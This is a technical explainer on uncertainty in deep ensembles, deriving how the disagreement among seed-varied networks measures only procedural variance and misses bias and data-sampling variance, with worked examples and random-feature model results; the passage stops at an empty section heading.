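# What the spread of a deep ensemble measures, and which errors it misses

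## Reducible error and how deep ensembles are built

A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks, called members, that share an architecture and a training dataset and differ only in their random starting weights and the random order in which they see the training examples. Because a neural network can fit the same data in many ways, the trained members give somewhat different predictions for the same input. The user takes the average as the prediction, which tends to be more accurate than a single network's. The members' spread, or disagreement, requires no extra training to compute, and practitioners widely read it as a measure of *epistemic uncertainty*, the part of the error that more knowledge could remove. Its counterpart is *aleatoric uncertainty*, the randomness in the outcome that would remain even for someone who knew everything about the input.

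The spread directly measures only how much a prediction depends on the random seed. A prediction can also be wrong because the training examples were unrepresentative, or because every network of this kind, trained in this way, makes the same mistake. Telling these errors apart requires definitions, which vary between papers.

### The recipe

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set out the standard version. It begins with what a single network outputs. A network for regression, where the outcome is a number, usually has one output, and training minimises its squared error. In the recipe it has two, a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\hat\sigma^2(x)$, and training minimises the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian distribution with that mean and variance. Up to a constant, the loss on an example $(x,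 y)$ is

$$\frac{\log \hat\sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\hat\sigma^2(x)}.$$

Raising the variance output decreases the second term and increases the first, so a large variance lowers the loss only where the outcomes lie far from $\mu(x)$. A classification network doesn't need a variance output, since it already outputs a probability for each class.

The user then trains $M$ such networks independently, with $M = 5$ as the recommended default. The original recipe optionally includes adversarial training, which adds copies of the training inputs with small changes chosen to raise the loss. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that it helped on some datasets but was not strictly necessary. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) describes a deep ensemble without it.

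Each member trains on the whole dataset. Bagging, the older alternative, trains each member on a random resample of the data, drawn with replacement, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried bagging and got worse results, and they found that random initial weights and random data order gave enough variety. They chose the full dataset for performance, but the choice also means that the spread comes only from the seed, since nothing else differs between members.

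The recipe weights the members equally. In classification, it averages their predicted probabilities. In regression, equal weighting gives a mixture of $M$ Gaussians, which the recipe replaces with a single Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the share of images whose top-ranked class was wrong fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten, so most of the gain came with the first five. A common heuristic at the time was to use the variance of several networks' predictions as the only measure of uncertainty. On a toy problem with 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this worked less well than learning the variance as a second output.

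### Noise, and the gap to the truth

Suppose that outcomes arise as $y = f(x) + \varepsilon$, where $f(x)$ is the average outcome at input $x$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2(x)$. If $x$ lists the features of a house and $y$ is its sale price, $f(x)$ is the average price of houses with those features, and $\varepsilon$ covers the fact that two houses with identical entries still sell for different sums. For a fixed prediction $h(x)$, the expected squared error on a new outcome is

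$$\mathbb{E}\,(y - h(x))^2 = \sigma^2(x) + (f(x) - h(x))^2.$$

The second term is the reducible error, which would be zero if we knew $f$ perfectly. In classification, it corresponds to the gap between the predicted class probabilities and the true ones, $p(y \mid x)$.

Which error counts as reducible depends on the features the learner is given. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates this with two classes that overlap when the learner sees one feature and separate cleanly when it also sees a second. The overlap looks like noise with one feature, but with both, the learner can learn to tell the classes apart. Once the features, the architecture and the data distribution are fixed, the distinction between noise and reducible error is sharp.

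### Where the reducible error comes from

The prediction $h$ depends on the training dataset $D$ and on the seed $s$, and both are accidents: another sample from the same population, or another seed, would have given another prediction. Textbooks such as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) divide the expected squared error into noise, squared bias and variance. With two sources of variation, the law of total variance divides the last term again, as Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, do for neural networks. Written out at one input $x$,

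$$\mathbb{E}\,(y-h_{D,s})^2 = \sigma^2 + \big(f - \mathbb{E}_{D,s}[h_{D,s}]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_s[h_{D,s}]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_s(h_{D,s})\big].$$

The terms differ in what one redraws.

- For the noise $\sigma^2$, redraw the outcome $y$ and leave the trained network alone.
- The squared bias compares the truth with the prediction averaged over all datasets and all seeds. It is what redrawing does not touch.
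- For the data-sampling variance, redraw the whole training set, average over all seeds for each set, and see how much these averages vary.
- For the procedural variance, keep the training set, redraw the seed, and take the variance of the predictions. Then average that variance over training sets.

Suppose the true value at some input is 10, the noise variance is 2, and only two datasets and two seeds are possible, with all combinations equally likely. Dataset A gives the predictions 6 and 8, and dataset B gives 9 and 13. The variance over seeds is 1 within A and 4 within B, so the procedural variance is their average, 2.5. The seed averages are 7 and 11, so the data-sampling variance is 4. The average of all four predictions is 9, so the squared bias is 1. The expected squared error of a single network is then 2 + 1 + 4 + 2.5 = 9.5.

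The seed has a larger effect under dataset B than under dataset A. Statisticians call this an interaction, and the formula above includes it in procedural variance. The two seeds average 7.5 and 10.5 over the datasets, and the variance of those averages is 2.25. The interaction adds only 0.25, which brings the procedural variance to 2.5.

Averaging the members reduces only the procedural variance. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, state that an ensemble of $M$ members divides this variance by $M$ and leaves the data-sampling variance unchanged. The bias also stays the same, because averaging does not change the expected prediction. With five members, the example's total falls from 9.5 to 7.5, and no number of members would bring it below 7.

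Bias has two parts, approximation error and estimation bias, a distinction that Jiménez and colleagues credit to Brown and Ali (2024). Both are defined using the best predictor in the model class. *Approximation error* is the expected loss of that predictor minus the loss of the truth. Fitting a straight line to a curve produces this error however much data there is, and statisticians call the situation misspecification. *Estimation bias* is the loss of the average prediction minus the loss of the best predictor in the class. It comes from finite data and from regularization (any method of limiting how closely a model fits the training data), and it can arise even when the class contains the truth. It can also be negative, because an average of models may lie outside the class. For example, an average of many one-split decision trees is a more complex function than any one of them.

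The decomposition is older than deep ensembles. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat brought bias and variance into neural network research in 1992, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles at the NIPS conference in 2017. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's survey, whose journal version dates from 2021, became a standard reference on the sources of uncertainty. Names for the parts of the decomposition still vary, and the same word can have opposite meanings, as the "approximation" entries below show. The match with the older schemes is rough in places.

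| Part of the reducible error | Hüllermeier and Waegeman | Huang and colleagues | Jiménez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | model uncertainty | model approximation error | approximation error |
| Estimation bias | approximation uncertainty | data variability | estimation bias |
| Data-sampling variance | approximation uncertainty | data variability | data uncertainty |
| Procedural variance | approximation uncertainty | procedural variability | procedural uncertainty |

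Learning theory uses another pair of terms, approximation error and estimation error. Estimation error is the whole gap in error between the trained model and the best model in its class. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) warns that this pair is similar to bias and variance but not the same.

### How users split an ensemble's uncertainty

None of the averages over datasets is available to someone who has one dataset and five trained networks. What they do have is the variance of the combined prediction, and it divides neatly. If member $m$ outputs the mean $\mu_m$ and the variance $\hat\sigma_m^2$, and $\mu_*$ is the average of the means, then the mixture has variance

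$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \hat\sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \mu_*)^2.$$

The first term, the average of the members' variance outputs, is usually called the "aleatoric" part. The second, the variance of their means, is called the "epistemic" part, and it is the spread. Jiménez and colleagues describe this as the most common split in regression. If the owner of dataset A above trains two members, with means 6 and 8 and variance outputs 1.5 and 2.5, the aleatoric part is 2, which happens to match the true noise, and the epistemic part is 1. The ensemble mean is 7 and the truth is 10, so the reducible error is 3² = 9, but the formula does not use the true value.

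In classification, entropy takes the place of variance. The entropy $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$ of a list of class probabilities is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally likely. Jain and Bates give the ensemble's version of the split as

$$I = H\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\Big) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m),$$

the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. The first term on the right is the total, the second is the aleatoric part, and the difference $I$, the mutual information, is the epistemic part. Take two members and two classes. If one member gives the first class a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5 and its entropy is 1 bit. Each member on its own has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If both members had given 0.5, the total would still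 be 1 bit, all of it aleatoric, and the mutual information zero. It would also be zero if both had given 0.9, whether or not 0.9 is anywhere near right.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured disagreement by summing the Kullback-Leibler divergences (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another) between each member's prediction and the average. This sum equals $M$ times the mutual information, so it is about 1.06 bits in the first case.

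### Two meanings of epistemic uncertainty

The name "mutual information" comes from Bayesian statistics, which defines epistemic uncertainty in a particular way. A Bayesian starts with a family of models, each given by a setting of the parameters $\theta$, puts a prior probability on the settings, and updates it with the data to a posterior. Epistemic uncertainty is then the mutual information between the next label and $\theta$, which is the amount by which learning the right parameters would reduce the uncertainty about the label. Jain and Bates use this definition and state its assumption that some setting of the parameters reproduces the true distribution exactly.

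Other authors use "epistemic uncertainty" to mean the whole gap to the truth. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty in classifiers, says that someone who knew $p(y \mid x)$ exactly would have no epistemic uncertainty at $x$. Jiménez and colleagues take it to be the expected deviation from the ground truth, including bias. In this wider sense, epistemic uncertainty is the same as reducible error.

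The two meanings of epistemic uncertainty agree on average if the Bayesian's assumptions hold. When the true parameters are drawn from the prior, the mutual information equals the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true label distribution and the posterior-averaged prediction, which is one way to measure the whole gap. The two meanings differ under misspecification, because the narrow one excludes misspecification error by definition. For example, a learner that fits straight lines to a curve will, with enough data, become certain about which line is best. Its narrow epistemic uncertainty then goes to zero, but the gap between the line and the curve remains.

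There is still a fair case for the narrow meaning, because one can compute it, at least in principle, from the model and the data, while the wide meaning refers to a truth that nobody knows. Hüllermeier and Waegeman, whose definition of epistemic uncertainty includes the choice of model class, concede that misspecification is very hard to capture and that nearly all inference proceeds as if the model were valid. They add that for classes as flexible as neural networks, the best model in the class can be assumed to be close to the truth. Jiménez and colleagues accept this argument for approximation error but not for estimation bias, and whether bias counts as epistemic uncertainty at all remains in dispute.

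The usual definition, "the part that more data would remove", does not distinguish between the two. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the mutual information only estimates how far predictive entropy would fall with unlimited data, and may estimate it poorly. Young (2026) gives a short counterexample in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. All training inputs are at $x = 0$, where the labels are coin flips. A hidden bit, itself a fair coin flip, fixes the label at $x = 1$. Data from $x = 0$ carries no information about that bit, so the mutual information at $x = 1$ stays at one bit however much of that data is collected. A single example from $x = 1$ removes it, so whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on which data one is allowed to collect.

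A deep ensemble does not quite compute the narrow quantity either. Its formula has the Bayesian form, but it averages over random seeds rather than over the posterior. Jain and Bates note that standard Bayesian formulations do not include randomness in the training procedure.

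## What disagreement between random seeds measures

### Why shared errors cancel

Take one input and an ensemble of $m$ members with predictions $h_1, \dots, h_m$, all from the same dataset $D$. Let $g_D$ be the average prediction over all possible seeds for that dataset, and let $\bar g$ be the average of $g_D$ over all possible datasets. The distance between member $i$ and the true value $f$ is then a sum of three gaps:

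$$h_i - f = (\bar g - f) + (g_D - \bar g) + (h_i - g_D).$$

The first gap is the bias. The second comes from this particular training sample, and the third from this member's seed. Since the members share a dataset, the first two gaps are the same for all of them. Subtracting the ensemble mean $\bar h$ from each prediction therefore removes both:

$$h_i - \bar h = (h_i - g_D) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_j (h_j - g_D).$$

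The spread depends only on differences between the members' predictions. If a flaw in the architecture lowered every prediction by 5, or an unlucky training sample raised them all by 3, the spread would not change. Similarly, weighing a parcel ten times on one scale shows how repeatable the readings are, but not whether they are all two kilos off.

Let $v_D$ be the variance of the prediction over seeds when the dataset is $D$. The law of total variance splits a single network's variance into the data-sampling variance, $\mathrm{Var}_D(g_D)$, and the procedural variance, $\mathbb{E}_D[v_D]$. For a given dataset, the ensemble members are independent draws from a distribution with mean $g_D$ and variance $v_D$. The spread is the sample variance of those draws, so it estimates $v_D$. Its average over datasets is the procedural variance, which includes neither the data-sampling variance nor the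 bias.

Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026) train ensembles to predict the energies of molecules in *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*. They state the result as an inequality, in which the seed spread, averaged over datasets, is at most the total variance. The two are equal only if every dataset gives the same seed-averaged prediction.

The argument holds only if $g_D$ is the average over seeds. In *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021) instead measured the seed's effect relative to the network that minimises the training error. The average difference between that network and the ones training actually produces may vary from dataset to dataset, so they had to assume it was constant. They later called this assumption too restrictive and replaced the draft with their 2023 paper. When the seed's effect is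 measured relative to $g_D$, it averages to zero over seeds on every dataset by definition.

The spread of an ensemble trained on one dataset estimates $v_D$ for that dataset, which can lie above or below the average over datasets because seed and data interact. The spread therefore depends on the data and can shrink with more of it. It does not measure how far the predictions would move as a group if the ensemble were trained on another sample of the same size.

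Ordinary linear regression is the most extreme case of this omission. When there are more examples than features and no feature is redundant, the squared error has a single minimum. Every seed reaches it if training runs long enough, so the spread is zero. But a different training sample would give a different line, and a standard formula gives how much these lines vary. Young states more generally that when the training objective uniquely determines the predictor, disagreement between seeds is lower than the epistemic uncertainty.

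### The correction for a small ensemble

The mixture formula that Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell use for deep ensembles divides the sum of squared deviations by $m$. This gives the exact variance of the members' means around their own average. As an estimate of $v_D$ it is too low, because the members lie closer to their own average than to $g_D$. For any set of predictions,

$$\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2 = \sum_i (h_i - g_D)^2 - m(\bar h - g_D)^2.$$

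Now average over seeds. The first sum on the right becomes $m v_D$. The mean of $m$ independent draws has variance $v_D/m$, so the last term becomes $v_D$. That leaves $(m-1)v_D$, and the unbiased estimate is

$$S^2 = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2.$$

Dataset A from the earlier example had two equally likely seeds, with predictions 6 and 8, so the variance was 1. Suppose we train two ensemble members on it, drawing each seed at random. Half the time both members get the same seed and the average squared deviation from their mean is 0. The other half it is 1. The expected value is therefore 0.5, half the true variance, and dividing by $m-1$ instead of $m$ corrects it to 1. With the usual five members, the uncorrected formula underestimates the variance by a fifth on average. From here on, "spread" means the corrected version, $S^2$.

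### What averaging removes

The example with datasets A and B already showed that averaging reduces only the procedural variance. For a given dataset, the ensemble mean $\bar h$ has expectation $g_D$ and variance $v_D/m$. Applying the law of total variance to it gives Proposition 3.2 of the 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar h) = \mathrm{Var}_D(g_D) + \frac{1}{m}\,\mathbb{E}_D[v_D].$$

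Adding the squared bias gives the expected reducible error of the mean:

$$\mathbb{E}(\bar h - f)^2 = \text{squared bias} + \text{data-sampling variance} + \frac{\text{procedural variance}}{m}.$$

Experiments by Huang and colleagues can be used to check this formula. In one, very wide networks learned a sum of sines of 16 inputs from 128 examples. The mean squared error was 0.00903 for one network, 0.00747 for an ensemble of two and 0.00637 for an ensemble of five. Huang and colleagues also built a predictor that, according to their theory, equals an ensemble with infinitely many members, and its error was 0.00600. This predictor needs one extra network, which starts from the same weights as the first but learns artificial labels that carry no information about the task. The extra network's output shows what the starting weights contributed, and subtracting that contribution from the first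 network's output leaves $g_D$.

If 0.00600 is the part that averaging can't remove, the removable part of a single network's error is 0.00303. The formula then predicts 0.00752 for two networks and 0.00661 for five. Both are well within the variation the paper reports for its measurements, and most of its other settings fit about as well.

A second result describes the same thing from the members' side, and it holds for every individual ensemble, with no averaging over datasets or seeds. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, called the members' average squared deviation from their mean the *ambiguity* of the ensemble. To relate it to error, split each member's error at the ensemble mean:

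$$h_i - f = (h_i - \bar h) + (\bar h - f).$$

Square both sides and average over the members. The cross term is $2(\bar h - f)$ times the average of $h_i - \bar h$, and that average is zero. Rearranging what is left gives the ambiguity decomposition:

$$(\bar h - f)^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i (h_i - f)^2 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2.$$

In words, the squared error of the mean equals the average squared error of the members minus the ambiguity. For dataset A, where the truth is 10 and the members predict 6 and 8, the members' squared errors are 16 and 4, which average 10. The ambiguity is 1, so the mean prediction of 7 has a squared error of 10 − 1 = 9. The identity also holds with the noisy outcome $y$ in place of $f$, and for any set of predictors, however they were produced. In their experiments, Krogh and Vedelsby held out different examples for each network.

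The formula subtracts ambiguity from the members' average error. Among ensembles whose members are equally accurate, the one that disagrees most therefore has the best mean, which is why Krogh and Vedelsby wrote "We want the networks to disagree!" Despite this, the formula gives some support to the common reading of disagreement as a warning that the prediction is wrong. A squared error can't be negative, so the members' average error is at least as large as the ambiguity. When an input has high ambiguity, the members are badly wrong on average, though their mean may still be accurate. Krogh and Vedelsby also point out that low ambiguity does not imply low error, because a strongly biased ensemble has low ambiguity when its networks all compute nearly the same function.

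One can measure ambiguity without labels because its formula does not include the true value, but measuring the members' average error requires labels. On an unlabelled input, one can therefore calculate how much lower the ensemble mean's error is than the members' average error, but not how large that average is.

### A worked example

Suppose that at some input the noise variance is 0.25, the squared bias is 0.09, the data-sampling variance is 0.02 and the procedural variance is 0.04. The expected reducible error of a single member is then 0.09 + 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.15. The table gives expected values for ensembles of different sizes.

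| Members | Reducible error of the mean | Ambiguity (divide by $m$) | Sum of the two | Spread (divide by $m-1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150 | 0 | 0.150 | undefined |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.020 | 0.150 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.118 | 0.032 | 0.150 | 0.040 |
| 10 | 0.114 | 0.036 | 0.150 | 0.040 |
| Infinitely many | 0.110 | 0.040 | 0.150 | 0.040 |

The ambiguity decomposition accounts for each row. With five members, subtracting the ambiguity of 0.032 from the single-member error of 0.15 gives 0.118, the error of the mean. As the ensemble grows, procedural variance moves from the error of the mean into the ambiguity, and their sum stays equal to the error of a single member. The spread of 0.04 is how much lower the error would be for an infinitely large ensemble than for a single network.

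Of the 0.118 that remains with five members, 0.11 is bias and data-sampling variance, and 0.008 is procedural error. So 93% of the remaining error comes from parts the spread doesn't measure. A user who took the spread of 0.04 as an estimate of the ensemble mean's reducible error would get about a third of the right number. The spread is also five times the procedural error left in the mean.

The spread can also be too large. If the bias and the data-sampling variance were both zero, the mean of five would have a reducible error of 0.008. If instead the squared bias were 0.90 and the data-sampling variance 0.02, the reducible error would be 0.928. The spread would be 0.04 in both cases, so we can't distinguish them from the five predictions at this input.

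Full deep ensembles also report a total variance, which adds the ambiguity to the average of the members' variance outputs. This total may not underestimate the ensemble's error even when the ambiguity does. Tolloso and colleagues use the ambiguity decomposition to show that this depends on the variance outputs. Suppose each member's variance output matched its own squared error. By the decomposition, the average of these outputs would equal the squared error of the ensemble mean plus the ambiguity. The total adds the ambiguity again, so it would exceed the squared error of the mean by twice the ambiguity. In the worked example, accurate variance outputs would average 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40, and the total would be 0.432. The expected squared error of the mean of five members, including noise, is 0.368, which is lower than the total by 0.064, or 2 × 0.032.

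In Tolloso and colleagues' molecular experiments, the total was still too small on data outside the training set. They attribute this to the variance outputs. Each network learns its variance output from its errors on the training examples, and those errors shrink as the network fits the examples, even if its errors on new molecules do not.

### What more members add

The spread of five members is only a rough estimate of the true spread over seeds. If predictions follow a Gaussian distribution over seeds, the standard error of the spread of $m$ members is $\sqrt{2/(m-1)}$ times the true value, which is 71% for five members and 14% for a hundred. If the true value is 0.04, nine in ten five-member ensembles will have a spread between about 0.007 and 0.095. With a hundred members, the range is 0.031 to 0.050. With five members, the difference between a spread of 0.02 and one of 0.06 on a single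 input may well be due to chance. Averages over many test inputs can be much steadier.

Extra members make the estimate more precise, but it still estimates $v_D$. Every new member comes from the same dataset and training procedure, so it is another draw from the same distribution. Jiménez and colleagues take the limit of infinitely many members, where the ensemble's "epistemic" term becomes exactly the variance over seeds at fixed data. The ensemble mean converges to $g_D$, which still contains the bias and the effect of the sample. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that members which converge to highly correlated solutions have a narrow spread even if the prediction they share is inaccurate.

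In a model that Young solves exactly, one can see what an infinite ensemble would report. The model is linear and has more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. The starting weights are random, with mean zero and variance $\alpha^2$. Gradient descent changes the weights only along directions that the training inputs span. In all other directions, the starting values survive training untouched. Let $P_N$ be the projection onto those other directions, $X$ the matrix of training inputs and $y$ the vector of training outcomes. The trained weights are then

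$$w = P_N w_0 + X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y,$$

where $w_0$ is the starting point. The second term is the same for all members. At a new input $x$, the variance over seeds therefore comes entirely from the first term, and it equals $\alpha^2 \lVert P_N x \rVert^2$.

Doubling $\alpha$ multiplies this variance by four but doesn't change the mean of an infinite ensemble, because the first term averages to zero. Someone could therefore set the spread to almost any value by choosing the initialization, without changing the error of the infinite ensemble's prediction. Young compares the result with a Bayesian analysis of the same model, in which the weights have a prior variance of $\tau^2$. The posterior variance at $x$ is $\tau^2 \lVert P_N x \rVert^2$, so the ensemble's variance differs from it by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$, which can be far above or below one. Because this factor is the same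 at every input, the ensemble would rank inputs by uncertainty exactly as the posterior does, even where its absolute values are meaningless.

Practical networks fall between this case and ordinary regression, where the seed has no effect. Where a network falls between them depends on early stopping and how the initial scale is tuned.

### The classification version

For a classifier with output probabilities $p_{D,s}$, the measure of disagreement is the mutual information from the earlier example. With all possible seeds in place of a few members, Jain and Bates write it as

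$$I_D = H\big(\mathbb{E}_s[p_{D,s}]\big) - \mathbb{E}_s\big[H(p_{D,s})\big].$$

This is the mutual information between the label and the seed, with the dataset held fixed. Adding and subtracting the entropy of the seed-averaged prediction gives a counterpart to the law of total variance:

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_{D,s}[p_{D,s}]\big) - \mathbb{E}_{D,s}\big[H(p_{D,s})\big] = \Big\{H\big(\mathbb{E}_{D,s}[p_{D,s}]\big) - \mathbb{E}_D\big[H(\mathbb{E}_s[p_{D,s}])\big]\Big\} + \mathbb{E}_D[I_D].$$

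The left side is the disagreement among networks that differ in both dataset and seed. The part in braces is the training sample's contribution, and the last term is the seed's. Jain and Bates derive this split for datasets they make by randomly reweighting the original, and the algebra is the same for fresh datasets. The split resembles the regression formula because both are instances of one law for *Bregman divergences*, a family of distance measures that includes squared error and the Kullback-Leibler divergence. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) uses that law to recover the split between data and procedure, and *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) applies a version of the law to finite deep ensembles.

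The earlier predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 for the first of two classes had a mutual information of 0.53 bits. If the dataset causes the whole difference, every seed gives 0.9 when trained on one dataset and 0.1 when trained on the other. The members of an ensemble trained on either dataset alone then all agree. Their mutual information is zero, and the 0.53 bits are all in the data-sampling term.

A small ensemble underestimates $I_D$ on average, as it does variance, because the average of a few members' predictions tends to have lower entropy than the average over all seeds. There is no exact correction like dividing by $m-1$, but when disagreement is small, the estimate is again on average roughly $(m-1)/m$ of the true value.

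The link between disagreement and the benefit of averaging is looser in classification. It stays exact for the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, because the ambiguity decomposition applies to each class separately. Under the logarithmic loss that classifiers usually minimise, mutual information does not always equal the error that averaging removes. If the true probability is 0.5 and two members predict 0.9 and 0.1, each has a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.74 bits from the truth, while their average is correct. Averaging therefore removes 0.74 bits of error, but the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

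## How network width changes the spread: two solvable models

The spread estimates the variance over seeds. How large that variance is compared with the errors the spread leaves out depends largely on the network's width, meaning the number of units in its hidden layers. Two simplified models with exact solutions show this. In a network with a random hidden layer, the spread is enormous at one particular width and then shrinks toward zero as the network gets wider, while the error of a very large ensemble stays the same. The other model is an infinitely wide network in which training adjusts every layer. Copies of it can still disagree, but how much they disagree doesn't depend on the labels.

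### A network with a random hidden layer

Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, study a network with one hidden layer, where the weights into that layer keep their random starting values. Each hidden unit therefore computes a fixed random function of the input, called a *random feature*. Training only sets the weights that combine the features into an output, so it amounts to linear regression on $w$ features, with a ridge penalty that keeps the output weights small. The seed determines which features the network has.

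Each of the $n$ training inputs is a list of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers. Each label is a linear function of the input, scaled to have variance 1, plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Adlam and Pennington let $n$, $d$ and $w$ go to infinity together at fixed ratios, because chance fluctuations then average out and each part of the error converges to a formula. Their analysis also covers labels generated by a wide nonlinear network, because they show that such labels give the same result in this limit as a linear target with extra noise.

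### When seed and data interact

The split between data-sampling and procedural variance starts by averaging over seeds for each dataset. One could just as well average over datasets for each seed first, which would give the same total variance but might divide it differently.

Suppose two datasets and two seeds are possible, and the truth is 9. The two seeds give predictions of 6 and 12 on dataset A, and 12 and 6 on dataset B. Within each dataset, the variance over seeds is 9, and both datasets average 9 over seeds, so the split used so far attributes all the variance to the seed. But for each seed, the variance over datasets is also 9, and both seeds average 9 over datasets, so the reverse split attributes all the variance to the data. A large ensemble trained on either dataset would have a spread of 9 and a mean with no error.

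Adlam and Pennington remove this ambiguity by giving the joint effect a term of its own. They require that for every set $S$ of random sources,

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[h \mid S]\big) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} V_T,$$

where $h$ is the prediction and $T$ runs over the non-empty subsets of $S$. In words, the variance that a group of sources explains is the sum of the terms that involve only those sources. They prove that exactly one decomposition satisfies this and treats all sources alike. Statisticians know it as functional ANOVA. With the seed and the dataset as the only sources, it has three terms: one for each source alone, and the *interaction variance*, which the two explain jointly beyond what each explains alone. In the example just given, the interaction is 9 and the other two terms are zero.

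The random feature model has three sources, because the dataset consists of inputs $X$ and label noise $\varepsilon$. Writing $P$ for the random parameters of the hidden layer, the terms are

$$\begin{aligned}
V_P &= \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[h \mid P]), \quad V_X = \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[h \mid X]), \quad V_\varepsilon = \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[h \mid \varepsilon]),\\
V_{PX} &= \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[h \mid P, X]) - V_P - V_X,\\
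V_{P\varepsilon} &= \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[h \mid P, \varepsilon]) - V_P - V_\varepsilon,\\
V_{X\varepsilon} &= \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[h \mid X, \varepsilon]) - V_X - V_\varepsilon,\\
V_{PX\varepsilon} &= \mathrm{Var}(h) - \text{the sum of the other six}.
\end{aligned}$$

(The definitions of $V_{P\varepsilon}$ and $V_{PX\varepsilon}$ printed in the paper condition on the wrong variables in places. The versions here follow from the relation above.)

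Fixing the dataset means fixing $X$ and $\varepsilon$, and together these explain $V_X + V_\varepsilon + V_{X\varepsilon}$. That sum is the data-sampling variance, and it survives averaging over seeds. The rest is what the spread estimates:

$$\text{procedural variance} = V_P + V_{PX} + V_{P\varepsilon} + V_{PX\varepsilon}.$$

So the spread includes every term with a $P$ in it, even where the seed matters only in combination with the data.

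### The interpolation threshold

When the network has at least as many features as training examples, it can fit every training label exactly, including the noise. The smallest width that allows this, $w = n$, is the *interpolation threshold*. At the threshold, only one set of output weights fits the data. It tends to contain very large weights of opposite signs, whose effects cancel at the training inputs but not elsewhere. The locations of the resulting errors depend on the combination of features and training examples.

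Adlam and Pennington prove that, with a ridge penalty of zero, the bias never rises with width, and that $V_{PX}$ and $V_{PX\varepsilon}$ go to infinity at the threshold while all other terms stay bounded. The terms $V_\varepsilon$ and $V_{P\varepsilon}$ are zero at every width, because a noise value affects the prediction only through the input it belongs to. The divergence at the threshold explains *double descent*, in which test error rises to a peak near the threshold and then falls again as the network grows. Because $V_{PX}$ diverges even without label noise, the peak doesn't require noise, but noise makes it worse.

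Above the threshold, with no ridge penalty, the formulas simplify a great deal. Let $B$ be the squared bias and let $a = (d/n)(1-\sqrt{B})^2$. Solving the equations in their theorem gives

$$\text{procedural variance} = \frac{\sqrt{B} + \sigma^2}{w/n - 1}, \qquad \text{data-sampling variance} = \frac{a}{1-a}\,(B + \sigma^2).$$

Neither $B$ nor $a$ depends on $w$. Past the threshold, extra width reduces the procedural variance and leaves everything else alone.

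The table applies these formulas to a case that Adlam and Pennington also simulated, with twice as many examples as input dimensions, tanh units and a noise variance of 0.2. The squared bias is 0.004 and the data-sampling variance is 0.158. The table reports only reducible error, which excludes the noise in a new outcome.

| Width ÷ examples | Spread | Error of one network | Error of the mean of five | Error of an infinite ensemble |
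|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.655 | 2.818 | 0.694 | 0.163 |
| 2 | 0.266 | 0.428 | 0.216 | 0.163 |
| 5 | 0.066 | 0.229 | 0.176 | 0.163 |
| 10 | 0.030 | 0.192 | 0.169 | 0.163 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.165 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| Infinite | 0 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.163 |

Just past the threshold, the spread is 16 times the error of an infinite ensemble and almost four times the error of the mean of five members. At a hundred features per example, the spread is less than 2% of either error. A user who judged uncertainty by the spread would conclude that it had fallen about a thousandfold from the narrowest of these ensembles to the widest, although the error of an infinite ensemble hadn't changed.

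Averaging over $m$ seeds divides each of the four seed terms by $m$. Averaging over $k$ independent datasets divides each term that involves $X$ or $\varepsilon$ by $k$. Both kinds of averaging shrink the interaction terms that cause the peak, and each lowered the peak in Adlam and Pennington's simulations. For a fixed total number of networks, the best ratio of datasets to seeds is $(V_X + V_\varepsilon + V_{X\varepsilon})/V_P$. Because $V_P$ vanishes as the width grows, very wide networks gain almost nothing from extra seeds but a lot from fresh data. Fresh data is rarely available in practice, so practitioners turn to the bootstrap.

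### Spread as the effect of more width

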